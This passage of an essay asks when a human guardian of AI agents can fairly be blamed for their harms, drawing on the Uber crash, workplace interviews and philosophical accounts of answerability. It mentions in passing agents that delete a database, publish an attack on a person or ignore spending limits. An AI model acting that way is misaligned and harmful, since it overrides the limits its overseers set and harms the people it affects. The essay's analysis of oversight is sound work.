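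The legal scholar Melanie Fink, in a 2025 commentary on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, similarly warns that overseers may become a "liability sponge". Her warning is a prediction, since the rule does not apply yet and no overseer has taken on liability under it. The Act also places its duties on organisations, so an overseer would be more likely to face an employer's discipline or a lawsuit than a regulator's fine.

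Elish's historical evidence comes from a few famous accidents, which show how blame can shift to the operator but not how often it does. The comparison with pilots is also imperfect, because a pilot can't reprogram the autopilot before take-off, whereas the clinic manager can usually decide in advance what her agents may pay and to whom.

Sometimes the nearest human is at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road. The board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly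 and doing too little about the complacency that comes from monitoring automation. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but it's hard to believe she deserved all the punishment when Uber had chosen to put one person in the car instead of two.

### Explaining decisions that somebody else made

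A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary jobs, without any accident. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers, held at their workplaces and lasting about 90 minutes each, about AI systems they had used for at least three months. The researchers sorted the systems into three roles, according to who decided and who had to answer for the decision.

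| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker must do | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Weigh the AI's suggestion and answer for the result | Six doctors |
| Arbiter | The AI system | Explain the decision to customers | Five bank employees |
| Manager | The AI system, in practice | Follow its directions or justify departing from them | Two crew members at a chain, a recruiter, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst |

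The bank employees were in the position Elish describes. Software approved or refused loans, and the employees had to tell the customers. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another had seen two friends in very similar circumstances apply, with one approved and the other refused, and could only apologize. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. Their experience suggested that the software had missed something important, but they had little opportunity to add the missing facts or change the result.

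In the manager role, workers often had some formal power to disagree, but using it was a burden. The recruiter's team could reject the AI's recommendation, but only those who did so had to explain themselves to their colleagues. One crew member wanted to know why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. Explaining a single shift would not have answered that, because the complaint was about a pattern. The analyst, by contrast, complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

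Lee and colleagues call the problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker still has to answer for a result after the power to decide it has moved to a machine. The study shows that this happens, but not how common it is or how much AI adds to it. Every arbiter system was in a bank and every assistant was in medicine, so the differences between the two types may come from the industries. Bank staff had to deliver other people's refusals long before AI, although they could telephone the person who had decided. The researchers did not interview customers, employers or the systems' designers. The systems supported or made decisions within fixed procedures, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and tools, so a guardian is likely, if anything, to find its conduct harder to explain.

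### The case for naming a human anyway

If nobody may blame the overseer, a company might say only that the agent made its own decision. In September 2026 MIT Sloan and the consultancy BCG published the views of a panel of 29 experts, 21 of whom (72 percent) agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Their agreement is informed opinion, not evidence of what has failed. MIT Sloan and BCG advise companies to name an accountable human for every decision.

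In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) distrust the word "autonomous" because it has two meanings. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. When a company attributes a deleted database to the agent's "autonomous behavior", it moves from one meaning to the other, and the explanation seems complete even though it identifies nobody. But one person set the agent's permissions, another designed its training and another authorised its use.

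That supports holding humans responsible, but they are probably three different people, and the person who was supposed to be watching may not be one of them. Medsker and Virmani share Elish's concern for workers. They argue that supposedly autonomous systems depend on the hidden work of annotators, moderators and junior operators, and that pretending the systems are autonomous exposes these workers to liability.

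A blanket excuse for guardians would also reward ignorance. If guardians could escape blame by not knowing, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had a reason not to read the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh before it appeared. So an excuse has to depend on what a guardian could have found out rather than what she knew.

MIT Sloan and BCG also advise companies to govern the whole system, which is hard to combine with naming a person for every decision. The $20,000 payment might have happened only because a supplier's mailbox was hacked, a filter treated new bank accounts as routine, an employer gave one person twenty agents, and the manager was busy checking something else. Each part might look tolerable by itself. But if every decision has a name beside it, an investigator will start with the person named beside the payment and may look no further. The manager's name would also appear beside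 up to 600 decisions an hour, so it would be almost no evidence that a person had decided anything.

The conflict eases if "every decision" includes those that people made before the agents ran. Somebody chose to give the manager twenty agents, and somebody configured the filter. These decisions are few, and a company that records who made them can govern the system and still name the people responsible, without pretending that the manager decided on each box of gloves.

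### Owing an explanation without being at fault

Saying that a guardian "could have stopped" an agent can mean that she could have intervened as it acted, or that she could have prevented the act earlier. A driver who has fallen asleep can't brake, but we still blame him if he set out knowing he was exhausted. Likewise, the manager could not have caught the payment as it went through, but a month earlier she may have been able to require approval for every new bank account.

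Baum and colleagues base their middle position, "strict moral answerability", on this earlier opportunity. The position develops the work of one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. Someone who is answerable has a duty to give their reasons to certain people when those people ask. As in strict liability, "strict" means that the duty holds even without fault. Blame follows only if the answer is inadequate.

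The people who may demand an answer are those whose interests the guardian's role required her to protect. At the clinic, they would include a patient who missed a vaccination because the agent cancelled an order. The patient's claim does not lapse because nobody can reconstruct what the agent was weighing. The manager might reply in several ways:

- she can **justify** what happened, by showing that her instructions were right and the agent's conduct was acceptable;
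- she can **excuse** it, by admitting that the instructions had a gap but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known;
- she can deny that the agent caused the harm, or that her role covered harm of that kind;
- failing all these, she can admit the fault and apologise.

The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people answer for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, so that they would have something to revise when they looked back. If the manager's instructions were faultless and the harm was unforeseeable, she would have nothing to revise and so nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that she had a chance to respond to the reasons against the harm when she took precautions, even if she had no such chance when it occurred.

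Kiener's reply is convincing for a guardian who wrote the agent's instructions and could change them, but much less so for one who took over the agent last week. It also implies that the bank employees were not answerable, at least for the refusals themselves, because they never had a chance to take precautions. They were passing on an explanation that the bank owed. That seems right, and it means that a company can't make someone answerable just by having them deal with the customer.

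### Did she have any control to begin with?

An opportunity to take precautions is worth little if the precautions have no effect. Baum and colleagues therefore draw on "meaningful human control", a theory with two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. **Tracking** requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. **Tracing** requires at least one human in the chain of design or use who understands what the system can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

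A system can track small reasons and miss larger ones. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but fail to follow its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an agent might fill in every order correctly but choose the cheapest vaccine supplier when the manager prefers a reliable one.

The bank's software failed to track the branch managers' reasons, because what they knew about a bankruptcy made little difference to the decision. The managers also could not have satisfied the tracing condition, since the software left them "in the dark", as one of them put it. Somebody else might have satisfied it, perhaps an engineer at the company that made the software. Tracing requires only one suitable human somewhere in the chain, and that human may not be the guardian, so an organisation can't rely on it to justify blaming her.

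Baum and colleagues assign responsibility according to what went wrong. If the guardian set reasonable terms and harm followed anyway, she owes an explanation but does not deserve blame. If she was careless in writing the instructions, reading the records or revising the rules, she may deserve ordinary blame. If the agent ignored clear terms because of how the provider built it, the provider must answer for the harm.

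More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. Medsker and Virmani argue that this can leave nobody clearly responsible, because no single person controls every link between a model's training and its mistake, and "the failure is everyone's and no one's". Baum and colleagues argue that several parties can be fully responsible at once, so the provider's duty to explain does not reduce the guardian's. Baum and colleagues have the better argument about explanations, since two parties can each give a full one without either having controlled everything. Compensation is different because a $20,000 loss is a fixed sum that somebody has to divide, and strict answerability does not determine how.

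In practice, being asked to explain a loss can be hard to tell apart from being accused of causing it. A manager whose head office summons her to explain a $20,000 loss will probably feel accused, even if philosophers distinguish the two. Elish's argument is about how people actually assign blame, and a distinction on paper won't change that. Keeping the meeting about what happened separate from any disciplinary decision would help, for much the same reason that American aviation protects pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations.

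### Luck and paperwork

Suppose two managers write identical instructions, but a fraudster hacks the email of only one manager's supplier. The managers acted equally well, yet they can face very different judgements because of events outside their control, which philosophers call **moral luck**. Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains under their scheme. It now lies in whether a guardian's instructions happened to anticipate what came up, rather than in whether the agent happened to behave well in a particular case. They argue that strict answerability prevents people from treating bad luck as a fault, because the guardian owes an answer either way and can still justify or excuse herself.

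People may not judge her answer so carefully. In a 1988 study, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient did well. The group should therefore judge the manager's instructions by what she could have known when she wrote them, which requires keeping dated versions. It could also ask the lucky manager to explain her instructions now and then, so that luck doesn't decide which guardians are scrutinized.

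The second difficulty is the "illusion of control" that well-kept records can create. Baum and colleagues say that their scheme makes the illusion easier to detect but does not prevent it. The manager could test for tracking by lowering the agent's spending limit from $500 to $300 and seeing what it does with a $400 order. If the order still goes through, her instructions weren't controlling the agent, and it makes little sense to blame her for writing them badly. Once she knows this, though, she no longer has that excuse if she leaves the agent running when she could stop it.

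### When the assignment is fair

It is fair to blame a guardian for a harm only if she had a real chance to prevent it, either at the time or beforehand. To have that chance, she needs to know what the agent can do, when it is unreliable and what it has done. A radiologist in the study by Lee and colleagues wanted the software to warn when a poor scan, or data unlike its training data, limited its performance. An agent's guardian needs the same kind of warning, as well as notice when the provider changes how the agent works.

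She also needs **time**, and she needs it before the agent's action takes effect. Someone who can check only 8 percent of the agents' actions can't reasonably be blamed for missing an ordinary error in the other 92 percent, though she can be blamed for choosing badly what to check. According to the technology site Stuff (2026), many companies bring people in only after a system has acted and a price looks wrong or a customer complains. By then they can correct the result, but they are no longer supervising. A person whose work starts after a payment has gone out may be responsible for how quickly she tries to recover it, but not for letting it through.

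Besides approving or refusing single requests, the guardian must have the **authority** to change the agent's limits, pause it, and refuse to take on more agents. The recruiter's experience shows how an organisation can grant such powers and still discourage people from using them. If the manager has to defend every pause to head office but never has to defend letting the agents run, she will pause them too rarely, and head office will share the blame.

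Authority is useless without **a stop that works**. The manager should be able to halt an agent, its sub-agents and any actions still waiting, from wherever she is likely to be when something goes wrong. She can test this by stopping the agent at a quiet time and checking whether any orders still go out. She is at fault if she never tests it, but if she reports that the stop doesn't work, the provider or employer has to fix it or switch the agent off.

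Finally, **providers and employers must take their share of the blame**. Baum and colleagues recognise that an employer's policies may restrict what a guardian can write into her instructions, but none of their cases directly covers an employer who gives a competent guardian too many agents. This is probably common, since extra guardians cost money. The employer should answer for the workload it chose, just as the provider answers for an agent that ignores its limits.

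The table applies these conditions to the fraudulent payment.

| Situation | Who owes the explanation | Who deserves the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The manager chose her one agent and set no rule for new bank accounts | The manager | The manager, since the fraud is familiar and the rule was easy to set |
| She set the rule, but the agent's software failed to enforce it | The manager and the provider | The provider, if it was careless |
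| The group gave her twenty agents and refused her request for a second guardian | The manager and the group | The group |
| The group gave her twenty agents, and she never mentioned that she couldn't check them | The manager and the group | Mostly the group, and the manager a little |
| A receptionist had to watch the agent but could not pause it | The clinic | Whoever gave him the job without the power to do it |

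The fourth case is the most debatable. The manager knew about the problem before anyone else and kept quiet. But she may have feared for her job, and the group could have worked out that nobody can check 600 actions an hour. She would be more to blame for her silence if the group had asked her directly. The group should ask how many agents she can oversee before she accepts the role and whenever it adds agents, and record her answer. If she says five and the group gives her twenty, the record will show that the group chose to leave fifteen agents with a guardian in name only.
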